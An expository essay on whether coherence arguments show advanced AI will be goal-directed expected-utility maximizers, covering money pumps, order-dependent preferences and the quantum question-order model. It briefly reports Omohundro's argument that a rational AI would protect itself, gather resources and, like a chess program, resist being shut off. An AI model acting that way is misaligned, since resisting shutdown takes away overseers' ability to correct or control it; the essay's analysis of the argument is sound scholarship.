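# Do coherence arguments for goal-directed AI survive order-dependent preferences?

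## The argument from coherence to goal-directed AI

A coherence argument claims that advanced artificial agents will behave as expected utility maximizers, because any other kind of agent incurs losses it could have avoided. An expected utility maximizer chooses as if it assigned a number to each possible outcome, weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and picked the option with the highest total. If the argument works, people can know something about how a very capable system will act before it is built and without knowing its goals.

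The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out a theory of choice under risk that became part of the foundations of economics. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied it to AI in 2007, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it over the following decade. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI will comply with expected utility theory, even while granting that humans often do not.

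### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

An agent that delivers parcels might prefer a parcel arriving today to one arriving tomorrow, and either of these to a parcel getting lost. A preference here is a comparison between two options that shows in how the agent would choose between them. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance that the parcel arrives today and a 30% chance that it gets lost.

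Suppose the agent's utilities are 10 for delivery today, 6 for tomorrow and 0 for a lost parcel. A slow road gets the parcel there tomorrow for certain, so its expected utility is 6. A fast road gives the 70/30 lottery, whose expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent takes it. If the risk of loss on the fast road rises to 50%, its expected utility falls to 5 and the agent takes the slow road. The 6 means only that the agent would be indifferent between the two roads if the fast one had a 60% chance of delivery today. It isn't an amount of money or pleasure. Doubling every utility and adding 3 would change the expected utilities of 6 and 7 to 15 and 17, and the agent would make the same choice.

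Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not begin with such numbers. They began with preferences alone and asked what has to be true of them for the numbers to exist. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to draw mathematicians into the field, restates their answer for a finite set of outcomes. Write L ≽ M when the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M, meaning that it likes L at least as much. There are four axioms:

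- Completeness: for any two lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N with a small enough share of N is better than M, and some mixture with a small enough share of L is worse.

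If the relation ≽ satisfies all four, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries L and M,

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \ \ge\ \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to outcome ω. The function is unique up to the kind of rescaling just described, from u to au + b with a positive. The converse holds too: anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

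The proof assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, the axioms guarantee exactly one probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. That p is the outcome's utility, which is 0.6 for the parcel that arrives tomorrow. Independence implies that replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble does not change how the agent ranks the lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best outcome is the sum in the formula.

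A result of this type is called a representation theorem, a proof that a utility function can describe any preferences that obey certain axioms. Some representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, also derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Each theorem shows that the agent's preferences can be described as if they came from a utility function, but not whether the agent stores or computes with one.

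### Losing money in a circle

The theorem gives no reason why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual way to supply one is to show what happens to an agent that doesn't.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap an option for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays a cent to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now has A again and three cents less. A hundred rounds cost it three dollars. No utility function fits these preferences, because u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A).

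This is the simplest money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it with less than it could have kept. Each step in such a cycle can seem reasonable. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a professor who must choose among three contracts, each of which trades a little prestige for a little salary. In every swap, the gain in one seems to outweigh the loss in the other. After bribing the dean with 20 dollars for each of three swaps, the professor is back to the original contract and has lost 60 dollars.

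The agent in the circle has followed a dominated strategy, a plan that the agent itself ranks below another available plan. Here the better plan was to refuse every trade. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives a case in which an observer can see the waste without knowing the agent's preferences. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Whatever an orange is worth to her, she has wasted three apples, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for less.

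A similar argument applies to independence. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, yet prefer a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. With u(0) set to zero, the first preference requires u(1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × u(5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. Yudkowsky turns this conflict into a loss with a coin toss and a switch. The toss decides whether the agent gets nothing or gets the option selected by the switch, which starts on the certain million. Before the toss, the agent faces the 50% and 45% lotteries, so it pays a penny to move the switch to the five-million gamble. If it wins the toss, it faces a choice between the certain million and the 90% chance of five million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back.

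An agent's beliefs can also lead it to a certain loss. Someone who gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70% will trade one apple for a ticket that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the ticket at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

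An obvious objection is that a sensible agent would foresee the trader's offers and avoid the loss. Gustafsson accepts this point and requires that the agent in a money pump know the whole series of offers in advance. Foresight does protect the agent from the circle of trades above. The agent predicts that it would accept the last trade and end up paying for A, so it stops after the first trade and keeps C. But the trader can rearrange the offers. Suppose the agent holds A, and the trader first asks for a cent to leave it alone with A. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B, and if it refuses B, the trader will offer C. At the last stage the agent would take C over A. One stage earlier, it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So at the first stage it is choosing between A minus a cent and B, and it pays the cent because it prefers A to B by more than that. It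 could have kept A for nothing by refusing three times, but its preferences at the later stages would lead it to trade A away.

### From money pumps to machines

With these pieces in place, the coherence argument runs as follows.

1. Agents whose choices no utility function can represent as expected utility maximization are liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
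3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as expected utility maximizers.
4. Agents of that kind are likely to be goal-directed: to push towards the same ends across many situations, and to gather resources and guard themselves along the way. So advanced artificial agents are likely to be goal-directed.

Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of this argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit. He thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey a particular list of axioms, and much easier to argue that disobeying them would create vulnerabilities. By this he meant ways of using up time, space, matter or energy with no benefit by the system's own standards. His example was an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley,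 and so drives in circles.

Omohundro's version of premise 2 rests on self-improvement. He recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution had never removed this mistake because it corrects only for situations that arise, and the bird's ancestors had not encountered shiny bumpers. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself, he argued, would look for its vulnerabilities ahead of time and remove them. For step 4, he argued that a rational agent with almost any goal would tend to use resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and search for new ways to reach its goal. For example, a chess program would resist being shut off, even though its programmers had not intended it to.

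Yudkowsky's version is more cautious about what an observer may conclude. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a powerful machine may go in circles somewhere. But he claims that humans will not be able to spot where, so they will do best to think of the machine as having consistent preferences. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, similarly claims only that strong and general optimization should remove violations of coherence that are easy enough for a human to predict. Levine's recent version replaces self-improvement with competition, which may select against agents that others can exploit. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, already scores their actions with a numerical reward, but considers the classical picture's assumption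 of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

Step 4 is less rigorous than the other steps. The research group AI Impacts points out in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that coherence does not logically imply goal-directedness, since every behaviour fits some utility function. The group accepts only that there is some pressure towards goal-directedness, of unknown strength.

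### What the theorem proves and what the argument assumes

Writers on AI have often treated the representation theorem as if it established premise 1. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the critics whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, objects that the two are different kinds of thing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with a formula. It does not involve trades, losses, exploitation or time, so it needs no assumptions about how an agent behaves from one moment to the next. A money-pump argument does need such assumptions. The circle of trades costs the agent nothing unless it acts on its preference at every offer. The version with foresight also assumes that the agent predicts its later choices correctly and decides at each point as though its problem began there, a principle philosophers call separability. These assumptions may be reasonable, but they are claims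 about agents and need to be defended.

An agent that violates one of these axioms may keep both its unusual preferences and its money. In the switch example, the agent pays its second penny only because it reconsiders the choice after the coin has landed. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), part of a continuing dispute, argues that an agent that adopts a plan and keeps to it can violate independence without being vulnerable to a money pump. Thornley makes a similar argument against completeness, that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by refusing any option it ranks below one it has already turned down.

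Gustafsson's book is the most thorough attempt to support premise 1, taking the axioms one by one. It defends money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but offers only something close to one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity will pay a fixed price to escape an arbitrarily small risk, which is odd but is not a sure loss. Gustafsson's conclusion is also about what rationality requires, so premise 2 has to supply the step from that to what an AI system will do.

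Yudkowsky says that his demonstrations are not proofs, and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. Roughly, the theorem shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences over results are complete and transitive, which are two of the properties that premise 1 was supposed to establish.

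It seems fair to reply that every theorem has hypotheses, and that whether to call a result a "coherence theorem" is partly a matter of words. One can even rule out cyclic preferences directly from the absence of money pumps. Let p(X, Y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from X to Y, negative if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose no series of trades that ends where it began has a positive total price. Then if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both positive, p(C, A) must be negative, since otherwise trading from A to B to C and back to A would make the trader a profit. But writing the price as p(X, Y) assumes that it depends only on the option the agent holds and the option on offer, and not on what the agent looked at beforehand.

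### One ranking, however the options arrive

The whole literature assumes that an agent's preferences do not depend on the order in which it considers options or answers questions. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem treats preference as a relation, which in mathematics is a set of pairs. The pair (L, M) either belongs to the set or does not, and the set does not record which lottery the agent considered first or which question it had just answered. Gustafsson explicitly assumes that the agent's preferences stay constant throughout the decision problem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes the agent that avoids dominated strategies as having a "consistent global preference ordering". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related criticism of work on human preferences, which they say wrongly treats those preferences as static and independent of context.

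Suppose the parcel agent has order-dependent preferences, meaning that its preferences between the same options change with the order in which it considers options or questions. It ranks the fast road above the slow one when it thinks about speed first, and below it when it thinks about safety first, even though the roads, the risks and the information are the same. Each ranking, extended to all lotteries, could satisfy all four axioms. The theorem would then give a utility function for each ranking, but none for the agent as a whole.

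An agent with order-dependent preferences may not lose anything. On any one occasion it has a single, well-behaved ranking, with no cycle for a trader to exploit. A loss seems to require something more, perhaps a trader who controls the order of the questions, or a ranking that shifts between trades without the agent foreseeing it. The standard money pumps therefore don't settle whether premise 1 holds for this agent. Does order-dependence by itself expose an agent to dominated strategies, or only when combined with particular assumptions about how the agent trades and plans? If it does cause losses, would a capable system get rid of its order-dependence, or find an easier way to stop losing money?

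## What it means for a preference to depend on order

An agent's choices can vary with order for several reasons, and only some of these involve a change of preference. Suppose an agent delivering parcels takes the fast road on Monday and the slow road on Tuesday, although neither the roads nor the risks have changed. It might favour whichever road comes last on its list, be indifferent between the two, or be reluctant to leave the road it is already on. These cases need separate treatment in a coherence argument, because a trader who can profit from the agent in one case may gain nothing in another.

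### Five things that look alike

The simplest case is a position effect, in which the agent's preference between two options changes with their places in a list. For example, an agent choosing between a slow road and a fast road might prefer whichever is listed second. Human judges show a milder form of this. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) collects evidence from figure skating, synchronized swimming, the Eurovision Song Contest and a competition for pianists and violinists. Judges tend to give more points as these events go on, so the last few contestants have an advantage.

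A position effect is an order-dependent preference unless the position carries information. For example, if a dispatcher always lists the safer road last, an agent that leans towards the last entry is using evidence sensibly. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, define a "frame" as observable information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. A position effect counts as an order-dependent preference only if position is a frame in this sense.

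A preference can also depend on the order in which the agent considers questions about the options, even when the list of options stays the same. For example, the parcel agent's choice of road depends on whether it considers speed or safety first. This counts as an order-dependent preference if the agent ends up with the same facts either way. The quantum model of judgment represents such cases by letting the answer to one question change the answer to the other.

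Attachment to what one already holds can look similar. In Salant and Rubinstein's version, the agent adds a bonus to the utility of the option it holds, and switches only if another option's utility is still higher. Suppose the fast road has an expected utility of 7, the slow road 6, and the bonus is 2. An agent on the slow road stays there, because 6 + 2 is more than 7. An agent on the fast road also stays, and an agent on neither picks the fast one. The blogger David MacIver defends this reluctance to switch in *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016). He argues that choosing between two new things is different from deciding whether to swap something one has for something else, and that people have good reason to ask more of a swap because they know how to live with what they have.

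For any given holding, an attached agent has the same preference whichever road it hears about first, so attachment alone does not make its preferences order-dependent. But if the agent takes the first road it sees, the order of the list determines what it holds, and so where it ends up. Rubinstein and Salant describe an experiment by Wendy Liu and Itamar Simonson that worked this way. Participants saw two products and kept one, then saw eight more one at a time, each time deciding whether to replace their current pick. Among those who finally bought something, about 14% bought the first product and 18% the second, compared with 10% each if all ten had sold equally.

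An agent may also use order only to break ties. Suppose both roads have an expected utility of 6 and the agent takes whichever is listed first. Its choice changes with the order, but its preference does not, because it is indifferent both times. If either road becomes a minute faster, this agent takes that road wherever it is listed, while an agent with a position effect worth more than a minute would still take whichever road is listed first.

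Finally, an agent can prefer one sequence of events to another. For example, it might prefer to deliver medicine before flowers. This preference is not order-dependent either, because the agent ranks the two sequences the same way whichever is mentioned first. The essay *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that a diagram of preferences between states of the world leaves out preferences like this. To include them, one has to define larger states, such as "the flowers have arrived, after the medicine". It is harder to say whether larger states can also account for a real position effect.

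### A good ranking in every order

Position effects and question effects both violate invariance, the requirement that preference not change with the order or wording in which the same options are presented. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman ranked the main assumptions of expected utility theory by how hard they are to reject. Independence was the easiest to reject, since many theorists had already dropped it. Some had also dropped transitivity, but all accepted invariance. Invariance is rarely stated as an axiom because the way a theory represents the options already assumes it. For instance, a theory that represents a gamble as a probability distribution gives the same value to two descriptions of the same distribution.

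People still violate invariance. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman review, respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 survived each stage, and the other read the same data as numbers of deaths. In the first group, 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% in the second. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

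For order, the requirement can be put exactly. Write L ≽ₒ M if the agent likes L at least as much as M after considering things in order o. Invariance requires that for any two orders o and o′,

$$L \succeq_{o} M \iff L \succeq_{o'} M.$$

Each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom restricts a single preference relation, so none of them links an agent's preferences across different orders. Transitivity, for example, connects three comparisons that the agent makes in order o, but does not constrain what it prefers in order o′.

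An agent can therefore satisfy all four axioms in every order and still violate invariance. For example, the parcel agent might also have a third road, of middling speed and safety. When the agent thinks about speed first, its utilities are 3 for the fast road, 2 for the middling one and 1 for the slow one. When it thinks about safety first, they are 1, 2 and 3. It ranks lotteries by their expected utility in both orders, so both rankings satisfy the axioms, but it prefers the fast road to the slow one in the first order and the slow road to the fast one in the second.

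This agent has no preference cycle. Combining "fast over middling" and "middling over slow" from the first ranking with "slow over fast" from the second gives something like a cycle, but the agent never has all three preferences at once. An observer who doesn't know about the two orders sees the agent choose the fast road or the slow road from the three, and never the middling one. From any two roads, however, the agent sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. No single transitive ranking fits these choices. To explain why the agent never takes the middling road from the three, the ranking would have to place another road above it, but then the agent would never take the middling road when offered only those two. Salant and Rubinstein give a case with the same structure, in which a person picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one.

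Order-dependence and cyclic preference are separate faults, because an agent can also have cyclic preferences without being order-dependent. *List-rationalizable choice* (Yildiz 2016) studies an agent that compares options in pairs, following a fixed internal list, and remembers only the current winner. Suppose that in direct comparisons a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, and that the agent's list is a, b, c. Offered all three, it first keeps a over b, then replaces a with c. It will choose c whatever order the options arrive in, because it always follows its own list.

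Human valuations can also be consistent with one another even when something arbitrary influenced the first one. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports six experiments in which an irrelevant number, in some cases taken from a participant's social security number, strongly influenced the first value people put on a familiar product or simple experience. People then made later valuations that were consistent with the first, putting higher values on clearly better or larger items. Someone who saw only one person's answers could easily have thought they came from stable preferences.

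### Choosing from a list

Rubinstein and Salant worked out how far an agent can respond to order and still have a single ranking. They define a list as a finite sequence of different options, and write D(L) for the option that the agent chooses from the list L. Their main condition is partition independence. Suppose an employer has a long list of applicants. The employer can choose from the whole list, or cut it in two, choose a winner from each part, and then choose between the two winners, in the order in which they stood. Partition independence requires the same result both ways:

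$$D(\langle L_1, L_2\rangle) = D\big(D(L_1),\, D(L_2)\big),$$

where ⟨L₁, L₂⟩ is the list L₁ followed by L₂. The condition is equivalent to another one, that deleting an option the agent did not choose never changes its choice.

Their theorem is that an agent satisfies partition independence exactly when it has an ordinary ranking, possibly with ties, and always picks a top-ranked option, using order only to break ties for the top. For each group of tied options, it either always picks the first one listed or always picks the last. Only one ranking and one set of tie-breaking rules fit its choices.

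The proof begins with the agent's choices between two options, a and b, shown in both orders. The agent picks either the same option both times, the first both times, or the last both times. If it picks a both times, a ranks above b. If its choice follows the position, the two are tied. Now suppose that a ranks above b, and b above c. By partition independence, D(a, b, c) = D(a, D(b, c)) = D(a, b) = a. Deleting b, which the agent did not choose, gives D(a, c) = a. The same steps on the reversed list give D(c, a) = a, so a ranks above c and the ranking is transitive. Similar steps show that ties are transitive, and that within any group of tied options the agent either always picks the first or always picks the last.

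The theorem covers some agents that seem to care a good deal about order. One example is the economist Herbert Simon's satisficer, who takes the first option that is good enough, or the last option if none is. Suppose a flat-hunter will accept any flat worth at least 5, and sees flats worth 3, 7, 9 and 2, in that order. They take the flat worth 7. Splitting the list in the middle doesn't change the choice. The flat-hunter picks the 7 from the first half and the 9 from the second, then picks the 7 from those two because it comes first. The theorem's ranking for this person has two levels, with all acceptable flats tied at the top, where the first one seen wins, and all unacceptable flats tied below them, where the last one seen wins.

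The theorem shows only that the flat-hunter chooses as if the acceptable flats were tied, which need not mean real indifference between them. The flat-hunter would be happier in the flat worth 9, and a friend who could arrange the viewings would put it first, as Salant and Rubinstein observe in their later paper. Coherence arguments also infer a ranking from choices, so the same caution applies to them.

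Partition independence also has a consequence that an observer can check without seeing the lists. Rubinstein and Salant prove that when options arrive in random order, an agent satisfies partition independence if and only if, whatever the probabilities of the different orders, adding options never makes the agent more likely to choose one that was already there. People may well violate this condition. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal, with seven papers recommended for the last free place and time to read only three. The papers were numbered arbitrarily, yet 79% of the students would have read paper 1 and only 14% paper 5. About 39% chose papers 1, 2 and 3, and another 19% chose 1, 4 and 7, the two ends and the middle. Rubinstein and Salant extrapolate that if there were nine papers, paper 5 would be in the middle and more people would probably read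 it, so adding two papers could improve its chances. They did not run the survey with nine papers.

### A bonus for the last item

The following example shows when the theorem does not apply. Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 1 to x, 0.8 to y and 0 to z, adds 0.5 to whichever option it sees last, and then picks the option with the highest score.

| List | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z | Choice |
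|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | x |
| x, y | 1 | 1.3 | – | y |
| y, x | 1.5 | 0.8 | – | x |
| y, z | – | 0.8 | 0.5 | y |

The agent picks x from the whole list x, y, z. If it first chooses between x and y, it picks y, because y now comes last and gets the bonus. It then chooses between y and z and keeps y. The options and their order are the same in both procedures, but in the second the agent ends with y, which without the bonus is worth 0.2 less to it than x. A trader who decides how to group the offers might try to profit from that difference.

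Between x and y the agent takes whichever comes last, and it takes either of them over z in both orders. If it satisfied partition independence, x and y would be tied above z, with ties going to the later option, so it would choose y from the list x, y, z. It chooses x because the bonus for coming last goes to z, which can't win even with the bonus. Testing an agent on pairs of options in both orders can therefore miss this kind of order-dependence.

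The order of a list affects the agent's choices only if the bonus is large enough. If the bonus were 0.1, y could score at most 0.9 and z at most 0.1, so the agent would choose x from every list that contains it, and y from every list that contains only y and z. The agent would still score options differently depending on their position, but its choices among these options would not show it.

A bonus for the option already held can also break partition independence. Suppose the agent goes through a list, holds the first item, and replaces the item it holds only with one worth over 0.5 more. Let a be worth 0, b worth 0.4 and c worth 0.8. On the list a, b, c, the agent keeps a when b comes up, because b is worth only 0.4 more, then replaces a with c, which is worth 0.8 more. But if it first chooses between b and c, it keeps b, because c is worth only 0.4 more. It then chooses between a and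 b, and keeps a for the same reason.

One remedy is to put every problem into a standard form before choosing. Tversky and Kahneman call this a canonical representation, and compare it to the way people see a white circle as round and white even from the side and in dim light. The last-item agent could sort its options alphabetically. It would then choose z from x, y and z whatever order they were presented in, so its choices from any given set would satisfy invariance. But it would still choose by position, taking y when only x and y were available. Sorting turns the position effect into a fixed convention, as *Prism-1* (2026) notes in a study of language models, whose answers also vary with the order of the options.

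### When thinking takes effort

In all these examples, the agent learns nothing new when the order changes. MacIver (2014), in *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, describes a different source of order-dependence: the agent has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows. He considers what happens when someone tries to find out such an agent's utility function by asking it a series of questions.

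Suppose an agent can take either 100 dollars, or 200 dollars if a set of 1,000 logical formulae is satisfiable, meaning that some way of marking their variables true or false makes all of them true at once. No known method finds such an assignment quickly in every case, so the agent takes the 100 dollars. Now suppose the agent first gets an easier offer of 100 dollars, or 200 dollars if one particular assignment makes all the formulae true. Checking one assignment is quick, so the agent checks it, finds that it works, and takes the 200 dollars. It now knows that the formulae are satisfiable, so it takes the 200 dollars again when it gets the original offer. Its choice on the original offer therefore depends on whether that offer comes first or second.

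Together, the answers look like a violation of transitivity. If the particular assignment works, the formulae are satisfiable, so a bet on satisfiability is at least as good as a bet on that assignment. The agent prefers the bet on the assignment to 100 dollars, yet it prefers 100 dollars to the bet on satisfiability when the questions come in the other order. To rule this out, the agent would have to solve the hard problem before answering anything. It could instead stick to its first answer and always take the 100 dollars. That would be consistent, but MacIver points out that the agent would then pass up an easy profit whenever someone showed it an assignment that worked.

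The agent's desire for money does not change. Suppose it maximizes expected dollars and at first gives the formulae a 30% chance of being satisfiable. The bet is then worth 60 dollars to it, so it takes the 100. After the check, the bet is worth 200. Salant and Rubinstein would not call the earlier question a frame, since it led the agent to learn something relevant. So MacIver's example shows that the preferences an agent expresses can depend on the order of questions, but not that its underlying preferences do. An agent that had already worked out every logical consequence of what it knew would answer the same way in both orders. Having all the facts would not make the parcel agent consistent, because it changes its ranking of the roads without learning anything.

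The distinction matters for AI because every real machine, however capable, has limited time to compute. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) adds such a limit to the theory of choice and proves that an agent subject to it can be objectively better off using rules of thumb that look irrational to an outside observer. A well-designed agent with limited computing time may therefore be right to violate some of the expected utility axioms.

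A 2003 result by Salant seems to favour the opposite conclusion. According to *Decisions over Sequences* (2022), Salant modelled the decision-maker as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, and found that choosing by a single ranking takes far fewer computational resources than other ways of choosing. The examples above show why. An agent with a fixed ranking needs to remember only the best option so far. The last-item agent, if it doesn't know when the list will end, has to remember both the latest option and the best of the earlier ones. The two results are compatible because Salant's machine starts with its ranking and only has to apply it, while the agent in MacIver's example has to do hard computation to find out how its options rank.

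## The quantum model of order effects

The parcel agent's ranking of the roads depends on whether it considers speed or safety first, although it learns nothing along the way. Ordinary probability theory gives no reason to expect this, because it assigns "yes to A and yes to B" the same probability whichever question comes first. Quantum mechanics uses a different probability theory, because in physics the order of two measurements can affect their results. Some psychologists use the mathematics of that theory to model human judgment, without making any claim about physics in the brain. An agent is quantum-like if its judgments follow the rules of this theory, whatever the agent is made of.

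### Answers as directions

*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) sets out a version of the model for survey questions. A drawing on a sheet of paper is enough to explain it. An arrow of length 1 from the centre of the sheet represents the agent's state of belief. This arrow is usually called the state vector and written ψ. A pair of perpendicular lines through the centre represents a yes/no question, with one line for each answer. The lines are perpendicular because nobody can give both answers at once.

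A perpendicular from the tip of the arrow meets the "yes" line at a point, and the probability of "yes" is the square of that point's distance from the centre. If the arrow makes an angle θ with the line, that distance is cos θ, so the probability is cos²θ. The probability of "no" is sin²θ, and by Pythagoras's theorem the two add up to 1.

Answering a question changes the state. Under the projection rule (the von Neumann–Lüders rule), the arrow moves onto the line of the answer just given and keeps its length of 1. An agent that has just said "yes" will therefore say "yes" again if asked again immediately, because the angle between the arrow and the "yes" line is now zero.

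Two questions are compatible if one set of perpendicular axes can serve for both. For two different questions, this takes more than two dimensions. With four axes, for example, each axis can stand for one combination of answers. The agent can then have settled answers to both questions, the order of the questions makes no difference, and the model gives the same results as ordinary probability theory. Incompatible questions need different sets of axes. On the sheet of paper, an arrow that lies on one of A's lines is at a slant to both of B's lines, so an agent that is certain about A must be uncertain about B. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* describes the move from one pair of lines to the other as a shift of viewpoint.

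The mathematics does not determine which questions are incompatible. Wang and Busemeyer expect incompatibility when a pair of questions is new or unusual and people have to construct their answers on the spot. They suggest that with enough experience of a pair, people may find one set of axes that works for both questions.

### An example with two questions

Suppose the state is at 0 degrees, "yes to A" is at 30 degrees and "yes to B" is at 60 degrees. The "no" lines are then at 120 and 150 degrees. If A comes first, the agent says yes with probability cos²30° = 0.75. After a yes, its state is at 30 degrees, which is 30 degrees from "yes to B", so it says yes to B with probability 0.75 as well. The probability of two yeses is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

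If B comes first, "yes to B" is 60 degrees from the initial state and has a probability of cos²60° = 0.25. After a yes, the state is at 60 degrees, and the agent says yes to A with probability 0.75. The probability of two yeses is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, a third of what it is when A comes first. The same method gives the probabilities of the other combinations.

| Answers | A first | B first |
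|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| No to A, yes to B | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| No to both | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |

The probability of a yes to question A is 75% when A is asked first and 37.5% when it is asked second. The corresponding probabilities for B are 25% and 62.5%. A yes to B is more likely when B is asked second, mainly because a yes to A, the more likely first answer, moves the state closer to "yes to B" than it was at the start.

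### The QQ equality

The probability that the two answers agree does not depend on the order. It is 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75 when A comes first, and 0.1875 + 0.5625 = 0.75 when B does. Wang and Busemeyer proved that this holds in their model for every state and every pair of yes/no questions. They called it the QQ equality, for "quantum question":

$$p_{AB}(\text{yes, yes}) + p_{AB}(\text{no, no}) = p_{BA}(\text{yes, yes}) + p_{BA}(\text{no, no}).$$

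The probability that the two answers differ is therefore also the same in both orders, which is how Wang and Busemeyer write the equality. Only these totals have to match. Each of the two middle rows of the table happens to stay the same, but in other examples one rises and the other falls by the same amount.

Whatever the agent answers first, its state moves to a line on the sheet of paper that is 30 degrees from the line for the matching answer to the other question. The agent therefore gives the matching answer with probability cos²30° = 0.75, regardless of its initial state or which question came first.

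The equality also holds in more dimensions, where an answer can correspond to a plane or a larger space instead of a line. Let P be the operation that projects a state onto the space for "yes to A", and Q the same for "yes to B". If I is the operation that leaves every state as it is, then I − P projects onto "no to A". Projecting twice onto the same space has the same effect as projecting once, so PP = P. The probability of yes to A and then yes to B is the squared length of QPψ, which equals ⟨ψ, PQPψ⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the inner product of two vectors. Likewise, the probability of no to A and then no to B is ⟨ψ, (I − P)(I − Q)(I − P)ψ⟩. Multiplying out and adding the two gives

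$$p_{AB}(\text{same answer}) = \langle \psi,\ (I - P - Q + PQ + QP)\,\psi \rangle.$$

Reversing the order of the questions means exchanging P and Q, and that leaves the expression as it was.

The equality is a demanding test because it contains no numbers that a researcher could adjust to fit the data. Ordinary probability theory can also allow for order effects, by using separate probabilities for when A comes first and when B comes first. But, as Wang and Busemeyer point out, nothing then connects the two sets of probabilities, so there is no reason for the equality to hold.

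### Clinton, Gore and 72 datasets

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the question about Clinton first, and half heard the question about Gore first. Clinton got a yes from 50% when his question came first, and Gore got a yes from 68% when his did. When their questions came second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3. Wang and Busemeyer tabulated the answers of the 879 people who gave a yes or a no.

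| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| Yes to Gore only | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| Two different answers | 22.14% | 22.46% |

The share of people who trusted both men was 7 points higher when the question about Gore came first, but the share who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same.

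Wang and Busemeyer also tested the equality on three other Gallup polls and two of their own laboratory experiments. It failed once, in a 1999 poll on whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The share of people who answered yes for one player and no for the other differed by 15 points between the two question orders. Interviewers had read out some background on each player before asking about him, whereas the proof assumes that only the first answer changes the state before the second question. This is a good reason to set the poll aside, but Wang and Busemeyer gave it after the poll's results were public.

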